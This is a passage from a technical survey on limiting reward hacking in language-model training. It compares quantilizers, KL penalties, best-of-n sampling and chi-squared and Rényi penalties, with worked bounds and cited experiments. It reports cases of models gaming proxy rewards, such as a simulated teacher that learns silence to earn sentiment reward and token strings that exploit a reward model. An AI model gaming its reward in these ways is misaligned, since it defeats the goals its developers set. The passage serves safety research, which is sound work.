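The bounded-reward guarantee applies to π*, and a trained model is never exactly π*. Any policy π scores β · KL(π ‖ π*) below the maximum of the training objective, so a score within some margin of the maximum only limits the model's KL divergence from π*. That limit still allows the model to make rare events much more likely than they are under π*.

With R = 1 and β = 0.1 as before, the cap of 22,000 means that a disaster with probability one in a trillion under γ has a probability below about one in 45 million under π*. If a trained model's objective is 0.1 below the maximum, a tenth of the reward range, its divergence from π* is 1 nat. By the rare-event inequality, such a model could cause the disaster 7% of the time. Nothing suggests that training would lead to that particular mistake, but the guarantee no longer rules it out.

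A language model may also be unable to represent π*. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with five possible outputs, of which three are valid. The reference model gives the valid outputs a total probability of one half, so the ideal policy at most doubles the probability of any of them. Dymetman compares two imperfect candidates. The first is valid 93% of the time and nearly keeps the original proportions among valid outputs. The second is valid 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output, making that output 4.9 times as likely as under the reference model. For β below about 0.064, the second candidate scores higher on the KL-penalised objective. Lowering β brings the ideal policy closer to the filtered reference model, but in this example it also leads training to favour the candidate further from that model. Dymetman argues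 that the same pressure pushes real models towards a handful of valid answers.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO and its variant GRPO stayed well below the highest reward possible at each KL value, even when they searched widely over training settings and kept the best runs. Best-of-n sampling came close to that maximum. They tested a summarisation model with 1 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model that had to respond safely to harmful prompts. The experiment measured average reward and KL, so it doesn't show how large individual ratios became, but it does mean we can't assume that a model trained with these algorithms has the ratios of π*.

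### KL values from published training runs

A q-quantilizer has a KL divergence of log(1/q), so a reported divergence of K nats corresponds to a quantilizer with 1/q = eᴷ. Keeping the top k of N samples is quantilizing with q = k/N, up to sampling error. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an earlier analysis in which Stiennon and colleagues plotted the average reward of the top k of N samples against a divergence of log(N/k).

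The next table converts some published targets and budgets, and shows the highest probability each limit allows for an event with a one-in-a-million probability under γ.

| Training run | KL (nats) | Matching 1/q | Maximum for the quantilizer | Maximum under the KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, descriptive writing | 6 | 403 | 0.04% | 48% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, small model with an automatic sentiment reward | 8 | 2,981 | 0.3% | 63% |
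| Ziegler and colleagues, positive writing; Cohen and colleagues, smaller budget | 10 | 22,026 | 2.2% | 76% |
| Cohen and colleagues, larger budget | 20 | 485 million | no limit | no limit |

These are divergences for a whole output or, in the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, for a whole conversation of 256 tokens. Some papers report much smaller numbers, and interpreting them requires knowing whether they are per output or per token. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) gives the conversion rule, which is that the divergence of a text is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), KL grew from 0.013 to 0.084 during a successful run on school-level mathematics problems. If 0.084 is for a whole answer, the matching 1/q is 1.09, and the model has barely moved. If it is an average per token, a 200-token answer has a divergence of 16.8 nats, and the matching 1/q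 is about 20 million.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* reports divergences typically below 100 nats, with a β of only 0.001. At that β, even 100 nats would subtract just 0.1 from the reward, and the paper suggests that the penalty might be unnecessary. A divergence of 100 nats corresponds to a 1/q of about 3 × 10⁴³.

A quantilizer with 1/q near 3,000 could still protect against harms that γ causes less than once in a billion outputs, since it would keep their probability below about three in a million. But it is hard to know that γ is that safe, because confirming such a rate by sampling would take billions of harmless outputs. At 20 nats, even a quantilizer gives no protection against anything that γ does more than once in 485 million outputs. A KL limit of 8 nats is already too loose for the one-in-a-billion harm, because it allows the probability of that harm to rise to about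 40%.

These figures are all worst cases. The training objective favours making a harmful output more likely only if the proxy reward scores that output highly, and most harmful outputs may score badly. But this protection depends on the proxy scoring harmful outputs correctly, whereas Taylor's guarantee holds even when it doesn't.

Experiments by Cohen and colleagues show what a policy can do within such a limit when the proxy does favour bad behaviour. They had a language model play a teacher and rewarded it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. The model's design prevented it from exceeding the KL budget. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and with 10 nats it often fell silent. A judge model preferred the untuned teacher to the 10-nat version in 85% of automated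 comparisons. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence.

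## Best-of-n sampling as an approximate quantilizer

A developer can cap each probability ratio, not just the average, without training anything. To do this, a program draws outputs from the reference model, scores them with the reward model and returns one that scores high enough. Best-of-n is a simpler, related method that returns the highest-scoring of n draws, and it also caps each ratio.

### A quantilizer by rejection sampling

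For a 0.1-quantilizer, the cut-off is the 90th percentile of the scores of γ's replies to the prompt. The program estimates it by drawing and scoring a batch of replies, then draws fresh replies until one reaches the cut-off and returns that reply. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) analyse this procedure in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* under the name "rewind-and-repeat". If a share w of γ's outputs reaches the cut-off, the result is Taylor's quantilizer with q = w, and returning an answer takes 1/w fresh draws on average.

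Estimating the cut-off adds some error. Suppose the program uses the tenth-highest score in a batch of 100 replies. The share of γ above that score averages about 10%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the share happens to be 5%, the cap on the ratios is 20 instead of the intended 10. Averaged over many batches, the ratio for the very best outputs is 11.1.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes a version that needs no cut-off. The program draws N outputs and picks one at random from the best k. An output x appears N · γ(x) times on average among the draws, and the program picks each copy with probability at most 1/k, so it returns x with probability at most N/k times γ(x). With N = 100 and k = 10, this cap is 10 times γ(x). The average percentile of the result is 0.946, compared with 0.95 for an exact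 0.1-quantilizer.

Sriraman and Block were looking for a penalty that would prevent reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in the proxy reward. Their penalty multiplies the part of each ratio above a limit M by the largest possible reward. Exceeding the limit then never gives a net gain, so the problem becomes Taylor's problem of maximising the proxy reward with every ratio capped at M. They prove that the solution is γ restricted to its top 1/M, which is a quantilizer. They don't cite Taylor, so they seem to have arrived at the design independently, like Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch.

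### The ratio and the KL divergence of best-of-n

Best-of-n is the case k = 1, with N equal to n. Its exact distribution follows from ranking γ's outputs by percentile. Let u be the share of γ's outputs that score no higher than x. If no two outputs tie, the percentile of a single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the probability ratio at percentile u:

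π(x) / γ(x) = n · uⁿ⁻¹

Since u is at most 1, the ratio never exceeds n. Taylor's argument for quantilizers therefore applies, and the expected hidden cost of best-of-n is at most n times that of γ, the same guarantee as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. A shorter proof gives the same bound. The output of best-of-n is one of the n draws, so its hidden cost can't exceed the total for all n, and the expected total is n times the expected hidden cost of γ.

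The KL divergence is the average of log(n · uⁿ⁻¹) over the outputs that best-of-n returns. The average of log u over those outputs is −1/n, so

KL = log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The best of n draws from γ has an average percentile of n/(n + 1). This is the probability that it beats one additional draw from γ, because each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best.

The next table compares best-of-10 with two quantilizers and with π*, the optimum under a KL penalty. The proxy reward is the percentile itself.

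| Policy | Average percentile | KL (nats) | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.950 | 2.30 | 10 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.909 | 1.40 | 10 |
| 0.246-quantilizer | 0.877 | 1.40 | 4.1 |
| π* with the same KL as best-of-10 | 0.910 | 1.40 | 11 |

With the same cap on cost, the quantilizer gets the higher proxy reward, as Taylor's theorem guarantees. Best-of-10 makes an answer 10 times as likely as it is under the base model only at the very top of the ranking. At the 90th percentile the ratio is 3.9, and about 35% of best-of-10's answers come from below that point. At equal KL divergence, however, best-of-10 gets the higher reward. Beirami and colleagues found the same when they compared best-of-n with rewind-and-repeat, though they noted that rewind-and-repeat raises reward more for a given amount of computation.

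Best-of-10 is somewhat safer than the 0.1-quantilizer unless the hidden costs are placed in the worst possible way. When costs are spread evenly over the top tenth of γ, the quantilizer multiplies them by 10 and best-of-10 by 6.5. When they are all at the very top, both methods multiply them by about 10.

### Ties, repeated outputs and altered sampling

The formulas for the ratio and the KL divergence assume continuous scores, so two draws never tie. Beirami and colleagues proved that for language models the KL formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, and best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. Best-of-n can at most double either output's probability, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n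 increases.

In the hotel example, which has only four possible replies, best-of-5 sampling produces a flattering reply 4.9% of the time. The true divergence is 0.73 nats, while the formula gives 0.81. The formula is accurate when n draws are unlikely to contain the same text twice, but it fails for questions with a predictable answer. Beirami and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" and found the formula loose even when n was about 20. These errors don't weaken the cost bound, because the short proof allows ties and repeats.

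Ties can also prevent a quantilizer from selecting an exact fraction of outputs. If 5% of γ's outputs score 10 and another 20% score 9, no cut-off selects exactly the top 10%. Accepting every 9 and 10 gives a milder quantilizer with q = 0.25. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a theoretical paper that covers quantilizers among other decision rules, gives the tied group only the probability needed to reach q. A program can do this by accepting every 10 and a random quarter of the 9s.

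Both methods also assume the draws come from γ itself. Developers often alter the sampling, either with a temperature below 1, which favours likely tokens, or with a top-p below 1, which discards the least likely tokens at each step. With a top-p of 0.9, each remaining token can become up to 1.11 times as likely, so a 200-token output can become up to 1.4 billion times as likely. A cap of n then holds relative to the altered distribution, so people have to trust that distribution instead of γ. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), a training method that compares each output's reward with those of reference outputs, draws the reference outputs at temperature 1 and top-p 1 to match its theory. For evaluation it uses temperatures of 0.6 and 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9.

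### How close best-of-n comes to the best trade-off

In the table, the average percentile of best-of-10 is less than 0.001 below that of π*. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also found a small gap for every n from 1 to 10,000 in their experiments with real reward models.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) explains why best-of-n comes close to the KL-penalised optimum by showing that it is the exact optimum of a KL-penalised objective with a different reward. If the reward is log u and β is 1/(n − 1), then the weight exp(r/β) equals uⁿ⁻¹, which is best-of-n's ratio up to a constant, so n sets the strength of the penalty. Because the reward is logarithmic, moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises it as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th. Best-of-n therefore does more to avoid bad outputs than to find outstanding ones. Like a quantilizer, it uses only the ranking of outputs.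 Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes it more robust to reward hacking than ordinary RLHF.

These comparisons measure the proxy reward. Results for true quality depend on how quality and the reward model's error are measured. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which the loss of true reward grows with the square root of n, even though the reward model's average error stays fixed. Sriraman and Block instead measure quality by how often a judge would prefer the chosen output to one from γ, and the reward model's error by how often it picks the wrong one of two outputs. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Their proof multiplies the reward model's error rate under γ by n, because best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it is under γ. Taylor's cost bound uses the same step.

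### Softened selection

Soft best-of-n draws n outputs from γ and returns one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β), instead of always returning the one with the highest reward. As β shrinks, this approaches best-of-n, and as β grows, it approaches a single draw from γ. With β fixed, the output distribution approaches π* as n grows, and *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) bounds the remaining distance.

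If rewards lie between 0 and R, the lottery is subject to two caps at once. The chance that it picks a particular candidate is largest when that candidate scores R and all the others score 0. This gives

π(x) / γ(x) ≤ n · exp(R/β) / ( exp(R/β) + n − 1 )

The right-hand side never exceeds n or exp(R/β). With n = 100 and R/β = 2, the cap is about 7. A developer can therefore draw many candidates without the cap rising along with n. Unlike the cap for a trained model, this one doesn't depend on reaching an optimum.

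*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) found in both theory and experiments that softening helps most when the proxy reward is poor. Other variants adjust the degree of caution automatically. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) sets it separately for each prompt, based on how the candidates' top scores are distributed. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) adjusts the reference model's temperature and the weights of several reward models, so any cap for that method is relative to the reference model at its new temperature.

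### Reward hacking without training

Selection alone can exploit a faulty reward. For example, the proxy reward could be an output's percentile, while the true value equals the proxy up to the 95th percentile and is zero above it.

| n, or 1/q | True value, best-of-n | True value, quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0 |

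Both methods do better than γ at first and then worse. At 10, the quantilizer loses 0.49 to hidden cost, the maximum under Taylor's bound here, while best-of-n loses 0.39. The quantilizer does better when q is well chosen and worse when q is much too small.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that true reward under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. It may only rise, only fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The same holds for Best-of-Poisson, a variant in which the number of candidates is one plus a Poisson random variable with mean μ. Its largest ratio is μ + 1, the average number of draws. When the rewards are percentiles, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the minimum possible for the same expected reward.

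A single peak is easy to search for, and their algorithm HedgeTune searches for it using a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores. In one test, a 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote 60,000 replies to one prompt. The researchers made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the top-scoring replies, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. When only the top 5% of replies were affected, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

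In a second test, they trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with a larger reward model standing in for human judgement. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were wrong. Each small model then scored 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts. Where hacking occurred, tuning found the peak in true reward. Where the proxy conflicted with true reward from the start, leaving γ alone worked best. The method needs true scores for calibration, and it maximises average quality, so it can't replace a cap when the concern is a rare disaster.

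A safety filter doesn't remove the problem. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study a pipeline that discards outputs a safety model rejects and returns the highest-scoring output that remains. Suppose 1% of γ's outputs are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe output. The pipeline returns one of them with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 10% at n = 10, 63% at n = 100 and 99% at n = 500. Picking at random from the top tenth of N draws keeps the probability at or below 10% for every N that is a multiple of 10. Wachi and colleagues prove a related limit, independent of n, for any policy that stays within a fixed distance of the filtered reference model. They point out that such limits stop selection from amplifying the filter's mistakes but don't correct those mistakes.

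### Copying best-of-n into a model's weights

Best-of-n takes n times as much computation per answer as ordinary sampling, so developers have looked for ways to train a model to give such answers in a single draw, which is called distillation. Sessa and colleagues' method, for example, minimises a weighted sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the model and the best-of-n distribution. On Google's Gemma models, it reached a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than standard reinforcement learning.

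The cap no longer holds for the distilled model, which writes its own texts instead of selecting from γ's samples and may assign high probability to texts that γ would almost never produce. As with π*, a small KL divergence from the target still allows rare events to become far more likely. The training signal is also approximate. In their summarisation experiments, Sessa and colleagues estimated each output's percentile from 16 samples per prompt. They note that errors in these estimates matter more as n grows, since the target depends on uⁿ⁻¹.

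Their practical algorithm also changes the target during training, by distilling best-of-2, making the result the new starting point and repeating. Best-of-2 applied to best-of-2 is best-of-4, so ten perfect rounds would give best-of-1,024, with a cap of 1,024 relative to the original γ. The algorithm doesn't fix the number of rounds in advance, so the cap can keep doubling for as long as training continues.

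In a reply on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, someone who co-wrote a proposal for risk-averse AI systems said that how to train a quantilizer is "an open problem". A commenter on an introduction to quantilizers said an option already exists for people who trust a language model as it stands before reinforcement learning. They can sample from it and choose at random among the best results, though the commenter expected the performance to be too poor for practical use.

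The two views are compatible, because one concerns training and the other sampling. Sampling provides the cap but takes roughly 1/q draws per answer. Sriraman and Block prove that, in the worst case, any method that can only sample from γ and score the results needs roughly M draws to match a policy whose ratios go up to M. A trained quantilizer would avoid these repeated draws, but its developers would need a way to keep every ratio below 1/q, including for outputs that never came up in training.

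## Reward errors with heavy tails and the penalties proposed against them

A KL penalty limits a model's divergence from γ but doesn't cap the largest ratio of the model's probabilities to γ's, so the model's expected hidden cost has no upper limit. Suppose that an event with probability p under γ has a hidden cost of 1/p and that everything else costs nothing. The expected cost under γ is p · (1/p) = 1 for any p, so a 0.1-quantilizer has an expected cost of at most 10. A policy limited to the same KL divergence as the quantilizer, log 10, can produce a one-in-a-million event about 20% of the time, so its expected cost can reach about 203,000. For a one-in-a-trillion event, it can reach 95 billion.

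As p shrinks, the cost grows much faster than the event's largest possible probability falls. Under a stricter KL limit, the expected cost still grows large, but at a smaller p. With a limit of 0.01 nats, a policy can produce the one-in-a-million event 0.16% of the time, for an expected cost of about 1,570. Taylor's guarantee needs only the average cost under γ, but no KL limit above zero can give a guarantee from that information alone.

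### What a KL limit requires of the cost

A KL limit does restrict expected cost if large costs are rare enough. The best possible value of the KL-penalised objective is β · log Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) under γ. The derivation works for any function, so the hidden cost c can take the place of the reward, and any positive number s can take the place of β. For a policy whose divergence from γ is at most K, this gives

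E_π[c] ≤ s · ( K + log E_γ[ exp(c/s) ] )

This is a form of the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. It is useful only if the average of exp(c/s) under γ, called an exponential moment, is finite for some s. Roughly, outputs must become exponentially rarer as their cost rises.

For example, suppose the share of γ's outputs that cost more than c is e⁻ᶜ, which makes the average cost 1. A KL limit of log 10 then keeps the expected cost below 4.9. A 0.1-quantilizer would have an expected cost of at most 3.3, so the two methods give fairly similar protection. But a designer has to know that the costs follow such a pattern, which can't be inferred from the average cost.

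*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) describes the KL penalty as a game like the one Taylor used for quantilizers. Maximising reward minus the penalty is equivalent to maximising reward against an imagined adversary that may alter the reward function within limits. For a KL penalty, the adversary may subtract any amounts Δr for which the average of exp(Δr/β) under γ is at most 1. It can subtract at most β · log(1/p) on an event of probability p, which is about 1.4 for a one-in-a-million event when β = 0.1. Taylor's adversary, allowed to subtract an average of 1 under γ, could subtract a million on the same event.

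### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* splits the proxy reward into the true value V and an error X. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under γ, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from γ. The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high threshold t and moving a small amount of probability, proportional to 1/t, to the outputs that score above t.

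In the following example, the share of γ's outputs that score above t is 1/t³, and the average score is 1.5. The new policy gives a total probability of 10/t to outputs that score above t.

| Threshold t | Share above t under γ | Share above t under the new policy | Average proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 16.3 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 |
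| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 |

Raising the threshold t keeps the same gain in reward but shrinks the divergence almost to zero. The divergence is roughly the probability moved, 10/t, times the logarithm of how rare outputs above t originally were, which here grows much more slowly than t. If the share above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, the logarithm would be t, and the same change would produce a divergence of about 10 nats at any threshold. A limit on KL therefore also limits the average reward when rewards are light-tailed.

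The result carries over to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text. Reweighting whole texts by their reward also determines a probability for each next token, so a model could in principle write according to the new distribution. If the true value is light-tailed, a tiny divergence keeps its average close to its average under γ. The proxy reward can then rise without limit while the model gets no better, the outcome the paper's title refers to. This can happen even if the error and the true value are not independent.

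The favourable theorem does require independence. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the average true value under π* grows without limit as β approaches zero. This happens because the weight exp((V + X)/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), and under independence the second factor does not affect the distribution of V. Training therefore raises true value as if the reward had been correct.

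Similar results hold for keeping only the outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which is what a quantilizer does. If the error is independent and heavy-tailed, and the tails meet slightly stronger conditions, the average true value of the selected outputs returns to γ's average as the threshold rises. A quantilizer with a very small q would then do no better than imitation. This is consistent with Taylor's theorem, which limits the harm at a given q but doesn't guarantee that selection will help.

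The assumption that the error is independent of true value is hard to relax. The paper gives an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value, but only mediocre outputs have noisy scores. At a high threshold, nearly all the selected outputs are mediocre ones that scored high by chance, so stricter selection stops improving true value.

### The tails of real reward models

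To find out which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked roughly like a bell curve, which is light-tailed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

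Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the team also searched for token strings that Starling scores too highly. The best string it found was extremely unlikely under the chat model. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Selecting high-scoring ordinary texts would raise average reward far more at the same divergence.

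These measurements are some evidence that training can't raise the scores of these two models enormously with almost no divergence. However, the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and a light-tailed score doesn't guarantee a light-tailed error. Overoptimization can also occur when the error is light-tailed, and other researchers have measured overoptimization in reward models of this general kind. The paper suggests that this happens because error and true value are not independent, as outputs with a large error may tend to have features that people dislike. It concludes that the KL penalty can't fully explain the success of RLHF.

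The measurements are even less informative about hidden costs in Taylor's sense. In the share-trading example, strategy A has a proxy reward of 50 and a true value of −50, so its error is 100. If the crash were a thousand times worse, the true value would fall and the error would rise by the same amount, leaving the proxy reward at 50. The scores could therefore look ordinary even if the hidden costs had a very heavy tail. This cancellation between true value and error, which the paper regards as unusual, occurs whenever a proxy ignores a kind of harm, and quantilizers were designed for that case.

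Even with a heavy-tailed reward, training might not find the worst policies. Many policies get high reward, and the training process determines which one the model ends up with. The paper predicts a bad outcome if developers hold KL at a fixed value, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some runs. Its example is a model that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how severely it does so. Once the reward is very high, the model gets more reward by exploiting more severely and letting quality slip than by exploiting less often. Clipping the reward to a fixed range prevents this, but a trading agent with clipped profits would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

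*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise reports that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. It also describes an experiment in which a policy was trained, under a KL penalty, to find meaningless token patterns that a reward model overrates. The rewards developed a heavier upper tail, and the target reward kept rising while the score from an independent reward model rose and then fell. A reward model that looks light-tailed in random samples may therefore behave differently once a policy is trained to exploit its errors.

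### Penalising the ratio instead of its logarithm

The chi-squared divergence is the average probability ratio, minus 1, with the average taken over the new policy's outputs:

χ²(π ‖ γ) = E_π[ π(x)/γ(x) ] − 1

An output with a ratio of 1,000 contributes 1,000 to this average, but only 6.9 to the KL divergence, which averages the logarithms of the ratios. The chi-squared divergence is therefore much more sensitive to large ratios. It is less strict than a cap on the largest ratio, and the two require a designer to know different things about the hidden cost.

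| Limit | What must be finite under γ | Limit on expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at most K | Average of exp(c/s) | s · (K + log E_γ[exp(c/s)]) |
| Average ratio at most A | Average of c² | √(A · E_γ[c²]) |
| Largest ratio at most M | Average of c | M · E_γ[c] |

The bound in the middle row follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product. It covers many heavy-tailed costs, including one whose tail shrinks like 1/t³. But it can't give a guarantee from the average cost alone, as the event with a cost of 1/p shows. Each limit here matches the 0.1-quantilizer, whose average ratio is 10.

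| Probability under γ | Cost of the event | Maximum expected cost, quantilizer | Maximum, average ratio of 10 | Maximum, KL of log 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10 | 31 | 64 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 10 | 3,001 | 203,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 10 | 95,000 | 130 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 trillion | 10 | 3 million | 95 billion |

Huang and colleagues, in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, chose the chi-squared penalty because it grows with the uncertainty about the reward. Developers fit a reward model to comparisons of γ's outputs, so they can estimate its mean squared error on those outputs. With that error in place of the cost, the formula in the middle row of the first table limits the average error under a new policy. For example, if the root-mean-square error is 0.1 under γ and the new policy's average ratio is 25, the average error under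 the new policy is at most 0.5.

The hotel example shows the effect on individual ratios. In the table, each method's strength is set so that all three have an expected proxy reward of 1.42.

| Method | Curt apology | Polite apology | Apology with a refund | Flattery | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 2.0 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 4.3 |
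| KL penalty | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 8.9 |

To apply this idea, Huang and colleagues modified direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO inverts the formula for π* to treat β times a reply's log ratio as its reward. Training adjusts the model until these implied rewards predict which reply people preferred. The new method replaces the log ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm, which corresponds to the combined penalty on the average ratio and the KL divergence. It also clips extreme values. A large implied reward therefore raises a reply's ratio far less than under DPO.

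Huang and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, the trained model does about as well as any policy with a modest average ratio, and never much worse than γ. Methods that rely on KL alone may need data covering every policy the model could learn. The proof assumes that true rewards lie in a fixed range, which is reasonable for the quality of a summary but rules out the rare, enormous harms that Taylor's theorem covers.

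The two divergences belong to a family, the Rényi divergences, which has a setting called the order. At order 1 the Rényi divergence is the KL divergence. At order 2 it is the logarithm of the average ratio, and at infinite order it is the logarithm of the largest ratio, which Taylor had measured in bits. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds* gives the best policy under a limit of order α above 1. Unless the limit is loose enough to allow only top-scoring outputs, the policy drops every output that scores below some threshold t, and the remaining ratios are proportional to

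(r(x) − t)^(1/(α − 1))

At order 2, an output's ratio is proportional to how far its reward exceeds the threshold. As the order rises, the exponent approaches zero, so the ratios of all outputs above the threshold approach the same value and the policy approaches a quantilizer. Designers can therefore choose an order that gives a compromise between the KL penalty and Taylor's quantilizer.

The same paper proves that limiting the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 keeps the proxy reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. It also tested the penalties on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, after making the proxy reward heavy-tailed by raising its scores to powers of up to 10. It used a stronger reward model's score to estimate true quality. This score rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. All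 runs used the same β, and Rényi divergence never decreases as its order increases, so part of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty rather than from its different form.

### Penalising the states an agent reaches

*Correlated Proxies* applies the chi-squared divergence to agents that act over many steps. A conventional KL penalty compares the actions two policies would take in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than γ each time is close to γ by this measure, but can leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The paper therefore compares how often each policy reaches each combination of state and action.

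The theory assumes that proxy and true reward have a correlation ρ above zero under γ's ordinary behaviour. For any policy that stays within the states and actions γ can reach,

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) · ( proxy gain / σ_proxy − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) )

A gain is the improvement over γ in average reward, and each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding reward under γ. With ρ = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.5 standard deviations and a χ² of 4, the true reward must improve by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² were 9, the formula would allow the true reward to fall by up to 0.375 standard deviations. In some cases a better policy exists but the formula guarantees no improvement for any policy, so the cautious choice is to keep γ.

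Rare disasters weaken this guarantee by greatly increasing the standard deviation of the true reward and lowering its correlation with a proxy that omits them. The inequality still holds, but it may permit an enormous loss. A designer who estimates ρ from samples without a disaster would not notice the problem, just as a user of Taylor's theorem could underestimate the average cost from such samples.

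The researchers tested the idea in traffic control, a pandemic simulation, diabetes care, a small grid world and RLHF, using the penalty strength that gave each method its highest true reward. In the diabetes simulation, where higher scores are better, γ scored −72.6 and training without a penalty scored −599. The conventional KL penalty on actions scored −73.4. Most of the improvement on that score came from applying KL to states as well as actions, which raised it to −48.9. Replacing KL with chi-squared raised it only a little further, to −47.6.

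For a chatbot that gives a single reply, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing visited states, so an RLHF experiment isolates the effect of the choice of divergence. The chi-squared penalty scored 16.94, the KL penalty 16.81 and γ 16.37. The difference between the penalties was small compared with the variation between runs of the KL version. Lambert notes that many alternatives to the KL penalty have appeared in papers but were dropped from the next model in the same line of work.

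### Costs that a second system can learn

The response to Taylor's September 2015 proof limited its adversarial second system to learnable cost functions because searching over all cost functions seemed impractical. A reply in the same discussion suggested a version without cost functions, in which the second system bets on whether an output came from the agent or from γ.

Suppose the bettor sees outputs that are equally likely to come from the agent or from γ, and can choose which ones to bet on. It wins $1 if the output came from the agent and loses $10 if it came from γ. It can make a profit on average only if some output is more than 10 times as likely under the agent as under γ. An agent that leaves no profitable bet therefore satisfies the cap for a 0.1-quantilizer. A trained bettor enforces the cap only on outputs it can recognise. *Correlated Proxies* trains a related network to tell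 the states the agent visits from those γ visits, but uses it to penalise the average ratio rather than to enforce a cap.

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) came closer to the proposal to learn the costs. They first trained an ordinary reward model on human comparisons. They then fine-tuned it to lower the scores of best-of-64 outputs relative to the scores of a reference policy's outputs, while still predicting the human comparisons. Where the comparisons leave the quality of a high-scoring output uncertain, the fine-tuned model learns to score it lower than the original model did.

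They tested the method on summarization, using models with 1 billion parameters. A larger language model judged how often each system's summaries were better than human-written ones.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL | Win rate without KL penalty | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to very poor summaries, while the pessimistic one produced the best result in the table. Adding the penalty lowered the pessimistic model's win rate. But the best result was only 0.6 percentage points above ordinary RLHF with a penalty. In the same test, DPO reached 38.8% and its chi-squared version 39.2%, so none of these methods had a large advantage.

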